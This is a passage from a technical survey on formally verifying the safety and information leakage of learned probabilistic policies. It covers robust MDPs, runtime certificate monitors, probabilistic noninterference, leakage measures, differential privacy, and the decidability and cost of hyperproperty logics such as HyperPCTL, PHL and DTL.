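All of these proofs are about a model of the environment, which may differ from the real environment. Suppose that "act" really causes harm with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1. With h = 0, each step from "ready" then leads to "harm" with probability 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05 and back to "ready" with probability 0.15, as before. The total harm probability doubles from 1/34 to 0.05/0.85 = 1/17, or about 0.059. The same policy now breaks the 5% bound, even though the original proof contains no mistake.

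One way to handle an imperfect environment model is to verify the policy against every environment that fits the data. A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of possible ones. Interval MDPs, which Bacci and Parker used for uncertainty about the policy's choices, are one example and can also describe uncertainty about the environment. The verifier then assumes the worst value in each range. If "act" causes harm with probability a, the total for h = 0 is 0.25a/0.85, which stays within 0.05 as long as a is at most 0.17. The certificate from the running example gives the same limit, since its expected next value from "ready" is 0.15 + 5a and it therefore remains valid for every a below 0.17.

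This makes the bound looser, and only more data can tighten it. Suppose developers try "act" *n* times and it causes harm 10% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, they can be 95% confident that *a* is at most 0.1 + √((ln 20) / (2*n*)).

| Tries of "act" | Upper limit on a | Resulting bound on harm, h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.222 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.139 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 0.112 | 0.033 |

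If *a* is 0.1, the true harm probability is 0.029 in every row. With only 100 tries, the verifier still can't certify this safe policy. It takes about 306 tries to lower the limit on *a* to 0.17.

Each additional unknown loosens the bound further. If the developers also have to estimate how often "check" returns to "ready", they must divide the permitted 5% error between two estimates, and the verifier computes the bound with both at their worst values. With 1,000 tries of each action, the bound on harm rises from 0.041 to 0.044. This bound is still based on the assumption that "check" never does harm. No number of harmless tries can prove that, and after 1,000 of them the probability of harm could still be as high as 0.003 at 95% confidence. In a model with a million state-action pairs, trying each one 1,000 times would take a billion tries.

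For the continuous systems in their experiments, Badings and colleagues leave robustness to changes in the environment for future work. Intervals also describe only the environment that produced the data, and that environment may change after deployment.

A monitor can check for such changes while the system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tests whether V still falls on average as the proof requires. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each step that V will fall by less than it should. While the certificate's conditions hold, no betting strategy can increase this wealth on average. The wealth is also never negative, so the three-line argument above applies, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 0.05. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20, the chance that it ever raises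 a false one is therefore at most 5%, however long it runs.

One of their examples is a robot that moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. Here V is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. With the largest stake, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.75 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.75, so the average factor is 1. If the robot meets a slope that is missing from the model and slips half the time, the average factor rises to 1.25.

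An alarm means that the proof no longer applies, but the policy may still be safe. If the robot slips 30% of the time on the slope, it still moves forward on average and reaches its target, although V falls more slowly than the certificate requires. The monitor also has no guaranteed detection rate and can test only the states that the system visits. In the running example with h = 0, a run leaves "ready" after 1.2 steps on average, so a monitor would need evidence from many requests, and harm could occur before it raised an alarm.

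## What noninterference means when behaviour is random

A bound on harm does not limit what a policy reveals. In the running example, the learned policy meets a harm bound of 0.06 for both values of the private bit h. But it chooses "act" with probability 0.25 when h = 0 and 0.5 when h = 1. Suppose that an observer sees the agent's first action and starts out thinking both values of h equally likely. If the action is "act", Bayes' rule gives

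P(h = 1 | act) = (0.5 · 0.5) / (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.25) = 2/3.

If the action is "check", the probability that h = 1 falls to 0.4.

A stricter harm bound would not prevent a policy from revealing h. If the agent had two versions of "check" with identical effects, a policy could choose between them according to h. That policy would never do harm, but its first action would reveal h with certainty.

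How much leaks also depends on what the observer can see. Someone who can't see the actions but can see whether the agent has finished still gets some evidence about h, because the agent is still in "ready" after one step with probability 0.15 when h = 0 and 0.10 when h = 1. Someone who learns only that the agent eventually finishes gets no evidence, because that happens with probability 1 either way. A definition of secrecy must therefore first specify what counts as low. Gray and Syverson (1998), in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, do this cautiously by measuring time with the best clock that the two sides share and counting silence as a signal.

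### Why possible outcomes are not enough

Many definitions of secrecy for systems with open choices are possibilistic, which means they compare what can happen and ignore how likely it is. Clarkson and colleagues express one of them, generalized noninterference, as a formula about three runs. For any two runs, there must be a third with the high inputs of the first and the low inputs and outputs of the second. A low observation then never rules out a high input. The learned policy satisfies this condition because every sequence of actions that is possible when h = 0 is also possible when h = 1.

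A system can satisfy a definition of noninterference that considers only which outputs are possible and still leak information through their probabilities. *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, by O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, describes a program that reads a secret number and outputs 0 or 1. It outputs 0 with probability 0.99 if the number is even and 0.01 if it is odd. Both outputs are always possible, so the program satisfies the definition, but a single output is usually enough to tell whether the number is even.

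The randomness may also come from outside the program. In *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, Volpano and Smith consider two concurrent threads. The first does some extra work if a secret x is 1, and then sets a public variable y to 1. The second sets y to 0. Either thread can finish last, so y can end up with either value whatever x is. But if a scheduler tosses a fair coin at each step to decide which thread runs, then in their smallest version y ends as 1 with probability 1/2 when x = 0 and 13/16 when x = 1. They fix this by executing the part that depends on the secret as one uninterruptible step, so that the extra work no longer affects which thread finishes last.

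Ignoring probabilities can also make a definition too strict. Observational determinism, another condition that Clarkson and colleagues formalise, requires all runs with the same low inputs to look the same to the observer. A policy that chooses its action by tossing a coin, without using h, fails this condition even though it reveals nothing about h.

### Secrets that arrive during the run

The simplest definition that uses probabilities concerns secrets that exist at the start. Two starting states s and s′ are low-equivalent if the observer cannot tell them apart. Initial-state noninterference requires that

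P(E from s) = P(E from s′)

for every such pair and every event E that the observer can recognise. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, use this version. Bayes' rule shows what it achieves. For an observation o,

P(h = 1 | o) / P(h = 0 | o) = [P(h = 1) / P(h = 0)] · [P(o | h = 1) / P(o | h = 0)].

If the definition holds, the last ratio is 1 for every possible observation, so the observer's odds never change, whatever they were at the start. For the learned policy, the ratio after "act" is 2.

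This definition can miss leaks of a secret that arrives after the start. Suppose the agent starts with a private bit k, which it never uses. It then receives a private message containing h, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and chooses "act" with probability 0.25 or 0.5 as before. For either value of k, the observer sees "act" first with probability 0.375, and the rest of the run doesn't depend on k either. The system therefore satisfies initial-state noninterference, even though its first action reveals as much about h as in the original example.

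A stronger condition applies at every step. Let H be everything that has happened on the high side so far, and L everything that the observer has seen. History-based noninterference requires that

P(next low output is o | H, L) = P(next low output is o | L)

for every output o and every pair of histories that can occur together. In the example with the message, the left side for "act" is 0.25 or 0.5, depending on h, and the right side is 0.375. The condition therefore fails, as it should.

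Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, credit this condition to James Gray and call it the original form of probabilistic noninterference. Gray and Syverson, however, call it the Applied Flow Model and use "probabilistic noninterference" only for a weaker condition about strategies.

That condition addresses the possibility that the high side may react to what it sees, which neither of the others states directly. The initial-state definition can cover future private messages only if they are fixed in advance, so that they can be written into the starting state. O'Neill and colleagues give the example of a login protocol that sends the user a challenge and waits for a response. The response depends on the challenge, so it cannot be part of the starting state.

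They also discuss a faulty encryption program, originally due to Wittbold and Johnson. In its random form, the program repeats three steps:

1. It tosses a fair coin to get a bit x and shows x to the high user.
2. It reads a private bit y from the high user.
3. It publishes 0 if x and y are equal and 1 if they differ.

If the user chooses y independently of x, the published bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and reveals nothing about y. But a user who wants to send a bit z can enter y = x when z = 0 and the opposite of x when z = 1. The published bit is then always z. If the program keeps x secret, the user can't do this and the program is secure.

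Strategy-based noninterference rules out such channels by requiring low observations to have the same probabilities whatever rule the high side uses to choose its inputs. Gray and Syverson are worried about malicious software on the high side rather than disloyal people, who could more easily "pass notes in the park". They prove that the condition holds exactly when the observer always knows the probability of the next low output before it arrives.

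The history-based condition is strictly stronger than the strategy-based one. Suppose a system tosses a coin, shows the high user the result, and then publishes it. Nothing the high user does can change what the public sees, so the strategy-based condition holds. The history-based condition fails because the high history already determines the next public output.

The history-based condition is the natural choice for a policy that keeps receiving private observations, because most of its secrets arrive after the start. In the induced Markov chain, these secrets come from random transitions, so there is no high user whose strategy could vary. If the policy's actions are the only low outputs, the condition requires that the probability of each action after any given low history not depend on the private observations that came with that history.

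The condition allows inferences from public data. If a user's public calendar shows weekly visits to a clinic, that evidence is part of L, and the policy may act on it.

### Measuring how much leaks

Noninterference gives only a yes or a no. Quantitative information flow measures the size of a leak by asking how much an observation helps an adversary. It represents the system as a table C, where C(x, y) is the probability of observation y if the secret is x. For the first action of the learned policy, the table is:

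| | "check" | "act" |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| h = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Let π(x) be the probability that the adversary gives to secret x beforehand. Bayes vulnerability is the adversary's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Before the observation it is the largest π(x), and afterwards it is

V = Σ max π(x) · C(x, y),

with the maximum over x and the sum over y. With even odds, "check" contributes 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.375 and "act" contributes 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. One action therefore raises the chance of guessing h from 0.5 to 0.625.

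Watching all the actions of a single request raises the probability of a correct guess only slightly further, to 0.631, because most requests end after one action. But h stays the same across requests, so an observer who sees the first action of ten separate requests guesses correctly with probability 0.80, and one who sees the first action of a hundred does so with probability above 0.99.

Bayes vulnerability can miss a leak when one value of the secret is much more likely than the other. Suppose only one user in ten has h = 1. The best guess is h = 0 both before the observation and after either action, so the chance of guessing correctly stays at 0.9. Yet the probability that h = 1 rises from 0.10 to 0.18 when the agent acts.

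That rise matters to someone who has more to gain from finding the rare users. A gain function g(w, x) gives the adversary's payoff for taking action w when the secret is x. Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Epsilon*, define the expected payoff before and after the observation as

V_g(π) = max Σ π(x) · g(w, x), with the maximum over w and the sum over x,

V_g(π, C) = Σ max Σ π(x) · C(x, y) · g(w, x), with the outer sum over y.

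The g-leakage is the adversary's best expected gain with the observation divided by its best expected gain without it. Bayes vulnerability is the special case in which w is a guess and the adversary gains 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose instead that the adversary gains 6 for correctly picking out a user with h = 1, 1 for correctly clearing a user with h = 0, and nothing for a mistake. Without an observation, it does best by clearing everyone, for an average gain of 0.9. After seeing the first action, it does better by clearing users when the agent checks and picking them out when the agent acts. The average gain is then 0.675 + 0.3 = 0.975, so the g-leakage is about 1.08.

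A designer rarely knows an adversary's beliefs or aims, but the Bayes capacity limits the g-leakage for all adversaries whose gains are never negative. This capacity is the sum of the largest entry in each column of the table. The limit holds because replacing each C(x, y) with the largest entry in its column cannot decrease V_g(π, C), and the result is the capacity times V_g(π). For the learned policy's first action, the capacity is 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, so observing that action cannot increase any such adversary's expected payoff by more than a quarter. An adversary guessing h reaches this limit when both values are equally likely, because the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

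### Differential privacy

Bayes capacity averages over observations, while differential privacy limits each one separately. Its original form compares databases that differ in one entry. The local form, which Gonze and colleagues study, compares any two values x and x′ of a secret and requires

C(x, y) ≤ e^ε · C(x′, y) for every observation y.

A smaller ε means more privacy, and ε = 0 means that the observation reveals nothing. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate this with a survey about an embarrassing activity. Each participant tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they toss again and answer yes or no according to the result. Someone who has engaged in the activity says yes with probability 0.75, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. For the first action of the learned policy, the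 largest ratio is 2, so ε is about 0.69.

A small ε also limits the average leak. *Differential Privacy* (2011) proves such a bound for Bayes vulnerability that holds for every prior belief of the adversary, and Gonze and colleagues note that e^ε is an upper limit on every g-leakage. But policies with the same ε can leak very different amounts on average:

| Chance of "act" if h = 0 | Chance of "act" if h = 1 | e^ε | Chance of guessing h, from even odds |
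|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.5005 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 0.667 |

But a bound on average leakage does not guarantee differential privacy for any ε, as *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (2020) recounts from earlier work. The running example shows this when the observer sees all the actions of a request. Each "check" is 1.5 times as likely when h = 0, so a run with n checks in a row and no "act" is 1.5ⁿ times as likely. Nothing limits n, so no finite ε covers every run. Long runs are so rare that they barely affect the average, so the chance of guessing h correctly is still only 0.631.

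### Systems that have to reveal something

The standard objection to noninterference is that useful systems cannot satisfy it. For example, a password checker has to tell the user whether the password was right, and that answer depends on the secret. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, therefore call noninterference too strict in practice. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, say much the same of total secrecy, their requirement that an observer can never rule out any state of the high side. Gray and Syverson concede that their own definitions have this problem. They expect real systems to be too complex to be free of covert channels, but defend the ideal as a way to establish what is possible.

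Declassification relaxes noninterference by deliberately letting a stated fact about the secret reach the observer. For the password checker, Clarkson and colleagues require two runs to have the same low outputs if they have the same low inputs and agree on whether the entered password is correct. The analogous rule for a random policy compares only starting states that agree on the declassified fact, and requires the same probabilities for everything the observer can see. Halpern and O'Neill instead let the designer list the facts that must stay secret.

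Either way, someone has to decide correctly in advance what may be revealed. The exception must be a fact about the secret, because every policy would pass if the exception were "whatever the agent's action shows". Disclosures that are harmless individually can also add up. An attacker who may keep guessing a four-digit PIN is certain to find it within 10,000 tries, although each answer reveals only what the rule allows. Declassification also doesn't distinguish partial leaks from full ones. In the running example, the only fact about h to declassify is h itself, so an agent that always acts when h = 1 and always checks when h = 0 would be as acceptable as the learned policy, which gives only a hint about h.

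Leakage bounds can distinguish partial leaks from full disclosure. Ahmadian and Torfah replace noninterference with a requirement that vulnerability stay below a chosen threshold. A limit of 0.63 on the chance of guessing h from the first action accepts the learned policy and rejects the one that reveals h outright. Similarly, noninterference rejects both a PIN checker and a program that prints the PIN, although one answer from the checker raises the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN only from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, while printing the PIN raises it to 1.

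The difficulty is choosing the measure and the threshold. An average can hide a rare but severe leak. Suppose there are a million equally likely passwords, and an agent prints the user's password in one request out of a thousand. The chance of guessing a password after one request is about 0.001, so the agent meets a limit of 0.01. It fails differential privacy for every ε, but so do the complete runs of the learned policy, where the extreme cases hardly ever occur. Gain functions can express that some secrets are worth more than others, but only if somebody can say what an adversary would gain.

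The threshold must also cover the whole time the secret stays the same. The limit of 0.63 holds for the first action of one request, but the observer can reach 0.80 after ten requests.

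## Logics that compare several runs, and what checking them costs

Noninterference compares runs, but the PCTL algorithm follows one run at a time. Self-composition addresses this by running several copies of a system side by side and treating them as one larger system. With two copies, a property of two runs of the original system becomes a property of one run of the larger system.

Each state of a Markov chain's k-fold self-composition is a list (s₁, …, sₖ) of the chain's states, one per copy. The copies move independently, so the probability of a joint step is the product of the k individual probabilities. In the running example, if one copy of the learned policy's chain starts with h = 0 and another with h = 1, both finish in the first step with probability 0.825 · 0.85, or about 0.70.

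Comparing k runs at once turns n states into nᵏ. For two runs, the six states of the example become 36 pairs, and the million states of the collision-avoidance chain built with COOL-MC would become a trillion pairs.

### HyperLTL

HyperLTL, which Clarkson and colleagues introduced for systems without probabilities, adds names for runs to LTL. A formula begins with quantifiers, ∀r for "every run r" and ∃r for "some run r". An LTL formula follows, in which each label says which run it refers to. For a deterministic system that receives all its inputs at the start, noninterference reads

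∀r. ∀r′. (r and r′ start with the same low inputs) → G (r and r′ have the same low outputs).

The agent that plays "check" if h = 0 and "act" if h = 1 fails because its two runs have the same low inputs but different low outputs.

A model checker finds such a failure by searching the two-fold self-composition for a reachable pair of states with different low outputs. Clarkson and colleagues show that, for a fixed formula with only one kind of quantifier, the memory needed for checking grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so checking takes polynomial time.

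The number of copies can still be a problem. A deterministic program with a uniformly distributed secret leaks at most n bits if at least two of any 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same low inputs look the same to the observer. HyperLTL can express this, but checking a limit of three bits takes nine copies of the program. If the program has 1,000 states, the nine copies have 10²⁷ joint states.

Mixing the two kinds of quantifier makes checking harder in another way. Generalized noninterference has the form ∀r. ∀r′. ∃r″, because it requires a matching third run for any two. A single pair of states can no longer refute the formula, since the checker has to show that every candidate for the third run fails. The checker can build an automaton that guesses the third run, but converting it into one that checks that every guess fails can make it exponentially larger. Each further alternation of quantifiers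 can cause another exponential increase. Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype that handles formulas such as this one. Its running time is exponential in program size and doubly exponential in formula length, which they call "impractical for real-world programs".

Developers may also want an algorithm that finds a controller to make a given system, the plant, satisfy a HyperLTL formula. This problem is decidable if the plant has finitely many states and the controller decides from the current state alone which transitions to block, because an algorithm can then check each of the finitely many possible controllers. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020) point out in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* that constructing a whole system from the formula alone is undecidable for several fragments of HyperLTL.

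### HyperPCTL for Markov chains

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour designed HyperPCTL to compare probabilities. Its quantifiers range over the states of a Markov chain, and each named state starts its own copy of the chain:

ψ ::= ∀s. ψ | ∃s. ψ | aₛ | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | p ⋈ p

p ::= P(Φ) | c | p + p | p − p | p · p

Here aₛ means that label a holds in the current state of the copy that started in s, c is a rational constant, and Φ is a "next" or "until" formula, as in PCTL. The main addition is that a formula can compare two probabilities with each other, as in

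∀s. ∀t. (startₛ ∧ startₜ) → P(F harmₛ) = P(F harmₜ).

This means that the probability of harm does not depend on the starting state. It is false for the learned policy, whose harm probability is 1/34 for h = 0 and 1/18 for h = 1. Arithmetic on probabilities also lets us express differential privacy. In the survey with coin tosses, the condition is P(F yesₛ) ≤ 3 · P(F yesₜ), and the same inequality must hold for "no".

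The model-checking algorithm extends the labelling method for PCTL:

1. For a formula with k quantifiers, build the k-fold self-composition.
2. Label its states with the subformulas that hold there, from the inside out, and calculate each probability as in PCTL.
3. Give a joint state the label ∃sᵢ. ψ if replacing its i-th entry with some state leads to a joint state that has the label ψ. For ∀sᵢ. ψ, every replacement must do so.
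4. Read off the answer from any joint state, since the full formula holds in all of them or in none.

In the formula about harm, each probability concerns only one copy, so a tool can skip the product and compute both probabilities on the original chain. It needs the product when a temporal operator refers to both copies at once. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's formula for probabilistic noninterference is of this kind. For starting states s and t that look the same to the observer, it requires

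P(G (P(X lowₛ) = P(X lowₜ))) = 1.

In words, the next low output must be equally likely in both copies at every step. This is too strict for systems that behave randomly, because the copies make their random choices separately. Take the agent that always checks, and let the observer see only whether it has finished. After one step, one copy may be in "done" and the other still in "ready". Their chances of being in "done" after the next step are 1 and 0.8, so the formula rejects an agent that reveals nothing about h. A better version compares the two probabilities only for as long as the copies have looked the same:

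P(alike U (alike ∧ P(X lowₛ) ≠ P(X lowₜ))) = 0,

where "alike" means that both copies currently show the same low labels. This version accepts the agent that always checks and rejects the learned policy. It can still reject a secure system, for example one that tosses a hidden coin and publishes the result a step later.

For a fixed formula, the algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the chain. The exponent grows with the number of quantifiers, and Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard in that number. Their proof uses a chain with two states, "true" and "false", each of which leads only to itself. A quantifier over states is then a quantifier over truth values, so HyperPCTL can express statements such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ". Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour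 leave open whether polynomial memory is always enough to check a formula. Most of their security formulas need only two quantifiers, so checking them usually squares the number of states.

### Formulas that quantify over policies

In an MDP, the probabilities depend on the policy, so a formula must also specify which policies it covers. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extends HyperPCTL with quantifiers ∀σ and ∃σ over policies and labels each named state with the policy that runs from it. A formula that begins ∀σ. ∀s(σ). ∀t(σ) compares two starting states under the same policy. A formula with two policy variables can treat the policies' choices as the secret. In one example, the nondeterministic choices represent the bits of an encryption key, and a second thread counts upward until the encryption finishes. The formula requires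 each final count to be equally likely under any two policies, and therefore for any two keys.

Unlike in PCTL model checking, one policy applies to the whole formula, so even a statement about all policies can hide a search for a special one. For example, take

∀σ. ∀s(σ). readyₛ → (P(F harmₛ) < 0.05 ∨ P(F harmₛ) > 0.05).

This formula is true exactly when no policy has a harm probability of 0.05. It is false in the running example, because a policy that tosses a fair coin once to choose its first action and always checks afterwards has a harm probability of 0.05. But deterministic memoryless policies can only have a harm probability of 0 or 0.1, so the formula is true if σ ranges over those alone.

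Checking HyperPCTL on MDPs is undecidable when policies may randomise and use memory. Dimitrova and colleagues prove the same for their logic PHL, which they developed independently at the same time. PHL can compare probabilities and also quantify over individual runs of a policy. Both proofs start from the undecidable problem of whether a probabilistic automaton has an infinite input word on which it visits accepting states infinitely often with positive probability.

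The proofs turn the automaton into an MDP in which the policy chooses the letters. Each state records the automaton's state and the last letter. A policy could normally adapt its letters to the automaton's random moves, which a fixed word cannot do. PHL can rule this out by comparing runs:

∃σ. (∃r:σ. ∀r′:σ. G (r and r′ show the same letter)) ∧ P(G F accept) > 0.

The first part requires all runs of σ to produce the same word, and the second requires the automaton to accept this word with positive probability. The formula thus makes the policy behave as if the state were hidden from it, as it is in a POMDP, and this is enough to make the problem undecidable again.

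Dimitrova and colleagues also give a check that can prove some PHL formulas but does not always reach an answer. It handles statements of the form "for all policies whose runs stay related in a certain way, a weighted sum of probabilities is within a bound". For example, when two robots share a warehouse, the first robot's chance of reaching a location ahead of the second should hardly depend on how the second moves. The check builds the self-composition of the MDP, removes the choices that break the relation, and uses a linear program to find the highest value of the sum that any single policy controlling all the copies can reach. If this value is within the bound, the formula holds. The check takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

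The result can be inconclusive because a policy that controls all the copies can base its choices in one copy on what happens in another. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin and the policy then picks heads or tails. If two copies run under separate policies, the second copy's pick matches the first copy's coin with probability 1/2. A joint policy can make the pick depend on that coin and match it every time. The check therefore calculates a probability of 1 and cannot confirm an upper bound of 1/2, although the bound holds for separate policies. A second procedure searches for counterexamples among deterministic policies with a fixed number of memory states. Checking PHL over these policies is decidable because there are finitely many of them.

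### Deterministic memoryless policies

Ábrahám and colleagues restrict HyperPCTL further, to deterministic policies without memory. Checking a formula with one policy quantifier is then NP-complete in the number of states if the quantifier is ∃ and coNP-complete if it is ∀. (A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a policy that violates the formula.) Membership in NP is easy to show because an algorithm can check a proposed policy on the chain it induces.

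The hardness proof encodes Boolean satisfiability, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂". One run visits the variables in order, and the policy's action at each one sets it to true or false. For each condition, a second run visits the same variables in step with the first and shows which value, if any, would satisfy the condition at that point. The formula requires each of these runs to agree with the first run at some step. Deciding whether a deterministic memoryless policy can meet an ordinary PCTL objective is also NP-complete, so comparing runs does not move the problem to a higher complexity class for these policies.

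To solve such problems in practice, Ábrahám and colleagues translate them into constraints for Z3, a solver that handles logical conditions and arithmetic together. The variables are:

- one for each state of the MDP, giving the policy's action there;
- a truth value for each joint state and subformula;
- a number for each joint state and probability;
- a distance to the target, which rules out false solutions just as it does in certificates for lower bounds.

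The constraints are the usual equations for the probabilities, each applying only if the policy has chosen the corresponding actions. If the formula is about some policy, a solution includes a policy that satisfies it. If the formula is about every policy, the solver searches for one that violates it.

A prototype gave the following times on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory:

| Task | States | Transitions | Time |
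|---|---|---|---|
| Timing leak in encryption, one-bit key | 24 | 46 | 6 s |
| Timing leak in encryption, three-bit key | 112 | 274 | 43 min |
| Timing leak in a password check, largest case | 140 | 302 | 85 min |
| Two threads, comparing secrets 0 and 15 | 35 | 83 | 28 min |
| Simulating a die with coin tosses, largest case | 20 | 404 | 16.6 h |

In the last task, the solver found a way to reproduce the six equal probabilities of a die using only a fair coin. Ábrahám and colleagues see much room for optimisation but attribute the long running times mainly to the difficulty of the problem. Even the largest of these models is thousands of times smaller than the chains that COOL-MC checked for one fixed policy.

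### Conditioning on what the observer has seen

HyperPCTL compares starting states, so it can miss a secret that arrives during the run. Disintegration Temporal Logic (DTL), by Carelli and Finkbeiner, avoids this by using conditional probabilities. In DTL, P(φ | [A]) is the probability of φ given everything that the labels in A have shown so far. Let h be the high input, l the low input and o the low output. Gray's history-based noninterference then becomes

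P(G (P(X o | [h, l, o]) = P(X o | [l, o]))) = 1.

The outer P(G …) = 1 requires the equality to hold at every step of almost every run.

DTL can also condition on a complete infinite run of some labels, written without brackets. For example,

P(P(bad | env) > 0.4) > 0.1

says that, with probability above 0.1, the environment behaves in a way that makes the system fail with probability above 0.4. The average failure probability could still be as low as 0.05, so a PCTL bound on the average would not reveal this concentration of failures. A single infinite run usually has probability 0, and dividing by that probability makes no sense. DTL instead uses the limit of the conditional probabilities given longer and longer beginnings of the run. The general theory behind this is called disintegration, hence the name.

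Checking full DTL is undecidable even for a Markov chain, where no policy is left to choose. The proof uses the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata again. The chain picks a random letter at each step and moves the automaton accordingly. Given the letters so far, the conditional probability of being in an accepting state is the probability that the automaton accepts that word. The formula

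P(F (P(accepting | [letters]) > 1/2)) > 0

is therefore true exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, because every finite word has a positive chance of appearing. The random letters take over the role that the policy's choices play in an MDP.

Noninterference avoids this problem because it only tests whether probabilities are equal. For each state s, let vₛ be the probability that the chain has produced a given full history and is now in s. Let wₛ be the same for the low part of that history, and pₛ the probability that the next low output from s is o. The condition is

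(Σ pₛvₛ) / (Σ vₛ) = (Σ pₛwₛ) / (Σ wₛ),

or, after multiplying out,

(Σ pₛvₛ) · (Σ wₛ) = (Σ pₛwₛ) · (Σ vₛ).

If the agent that learns h from a private message receives h = 0, then v = (0.5, 0), w = (0.5, 0.5) and, for the output "act", p = (0.25, 0.5). The left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.1875, so the agent fails.

There are infinitely many histories to check, but the equation is linear in the products vₛwₜ, and a chain with N states has only N² of these. Each further step of a history also changes the products linearly. Carelli and Finkbeiner's algorithm starts with all the lists of products that satisfy the equation now, then keeps only those that still satisfy it after one more step, after two, and so on. The remaining lists form a linear space that loses at least one dimension whenever it shrinks, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds. The algorithm then checks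 whether the chain's starting values are in the space. A threshold such as "> 1/2" does not define a linear space, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

This linear fragment of DTL can also express perfect secrecy of encryption. Checking a formula in the fragment takes time polynomial in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula. The polynomial has a high degree, though, because the algorithm also tracks the current state, which brings the number of dimensions to at least N³ for a chain with N states, or at least a billion for 1,000 states.

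The qualitative fragment of DTL allows conditioning on infinite runs, but formulas can only test whether inner probabilities are positive or equal to 1. The memory needed to check it is bounded by a tower of exponentials (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). The tower's height grows with the number of alternations between the two tests, and each "until" counts as two more alternations. The algorithm also requires every state to have a unique combination of labels. When a formula conditions on an environment's whole run, the rest of the system must not influence that environment. A robot that moves the objects around it would violate this requirement.

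### What fixing the policy saves

The table shows how hard checking is for each combination of logic, model and policies. "Fixed" means the model is the chain induced by one known policy.

| Property | Model | Policies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCTL without step bounds | Chain or MDP | Fixed, or all | Polynomial in the model |
| HyperLTL, one kind of quantifier | Finite system without probabilities | All choices open | Polynomial in the model |
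| HyperLTL, alternating quantifiers | Finite system without probabilities | All choices open | Decidable, rising steeply with each alternation |
| HyperPCTL | Chain | Fixed | Polynomial in the chain, PSPACE-hard in the number of quantifiers |
| HyperPCTL, one policy quantifier | MDP | Deterministic, memoryless | NP-complete for ∃, coNP-complete for ∀ |
| PHL | MDP | Deterministic, bounded memory | Decidable |
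| HyperPCTL or PHL | MDP | Randomised, with memory | Undecidable |
| DTL, equalities only | Chain | Fixed | Polynomial in the chain, exponential in the formula |
| DTL, qualitative | Chain, with the conditions above | Fixed | Tower of exponentials |
| DTL, full | Chain | Fixed | Undecidable |

Once a network is trained, its policy is fixed, so verifying it doesn't require a search over policies. A developer who wants to know whether the network leaks a secret can build its induced chain and check a HyperPCTL formula, or Gray's condition in DTL, in time polynomial in the size of that chain. This can also be the only sound option, because a proof about all deterministic policies does not apply to a network that samples its actions from a softmax output.

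Comparing runs makes the problem of the chain's size worse. PCTL checking can handle a policy with a million reachable states, but comparing two of its runs can require the product of the chain with itself, which has a trillion pairs of states and is too large to check. Some comparisons, such as the formula about harm, don't need the product, and the next section gives efficient methods for more of them.

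Fixing the agent's policy also leaves everyone else's choices open. If a user can choose private inputs in response to the agent's actions, or an attacker can decide when each thread runs, the model is still an MDP, but the user or attacker now picks the policy, and the results for MDPs apply to those policies. The problem is decidable if the verifier considers only deterministic memoryless attackers, but the proof then doesn't cover an attacker who remembers earlier answers.

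## Comparing probabilities in polynomial time

Some comparisons, such as whether harm is equally likely for h = 0 and h = 1, don't require a checker to follow two runs in step. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that checks these comparisons over all policies, including those with memory and randomness. HyperPCTL as a whole is undecidable for such policies. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026), by the same group, extends the method.

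### Relational properties

Let P[s, σ](F T) be the probability that a run from state s under policy σ reaches the target set T. A relational reachability property says that there are policies for which a weighted sum of such probabilities satisfies

q₁ · P[s₁, σ₁](F T₁) + … + qₘ · P[sₘ, σₘ](F Tₘ) ⋈ q,

where ⋈ can be an inequality, an equality or "within ε of". The starts, targets and policies may be the same or different. A statement about all policies is the negation of a statement about some policy, so the same algorithm covers both.

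One such property is that harm is at least twice as likely from s as from t under every policy. Another compares two policies. Gerlach and colleagues model a robot that follows a fixed route across a grid while a janitor, controlled by the policy, may get in its way. If every pair of policies gives nearly the same probability that the robot arrives, the janitor makes almost no difference. This holds when the janitor starts in the robot's target corner, but not when the janitor starts in the cell next to that corner, where it can always stop the robot.

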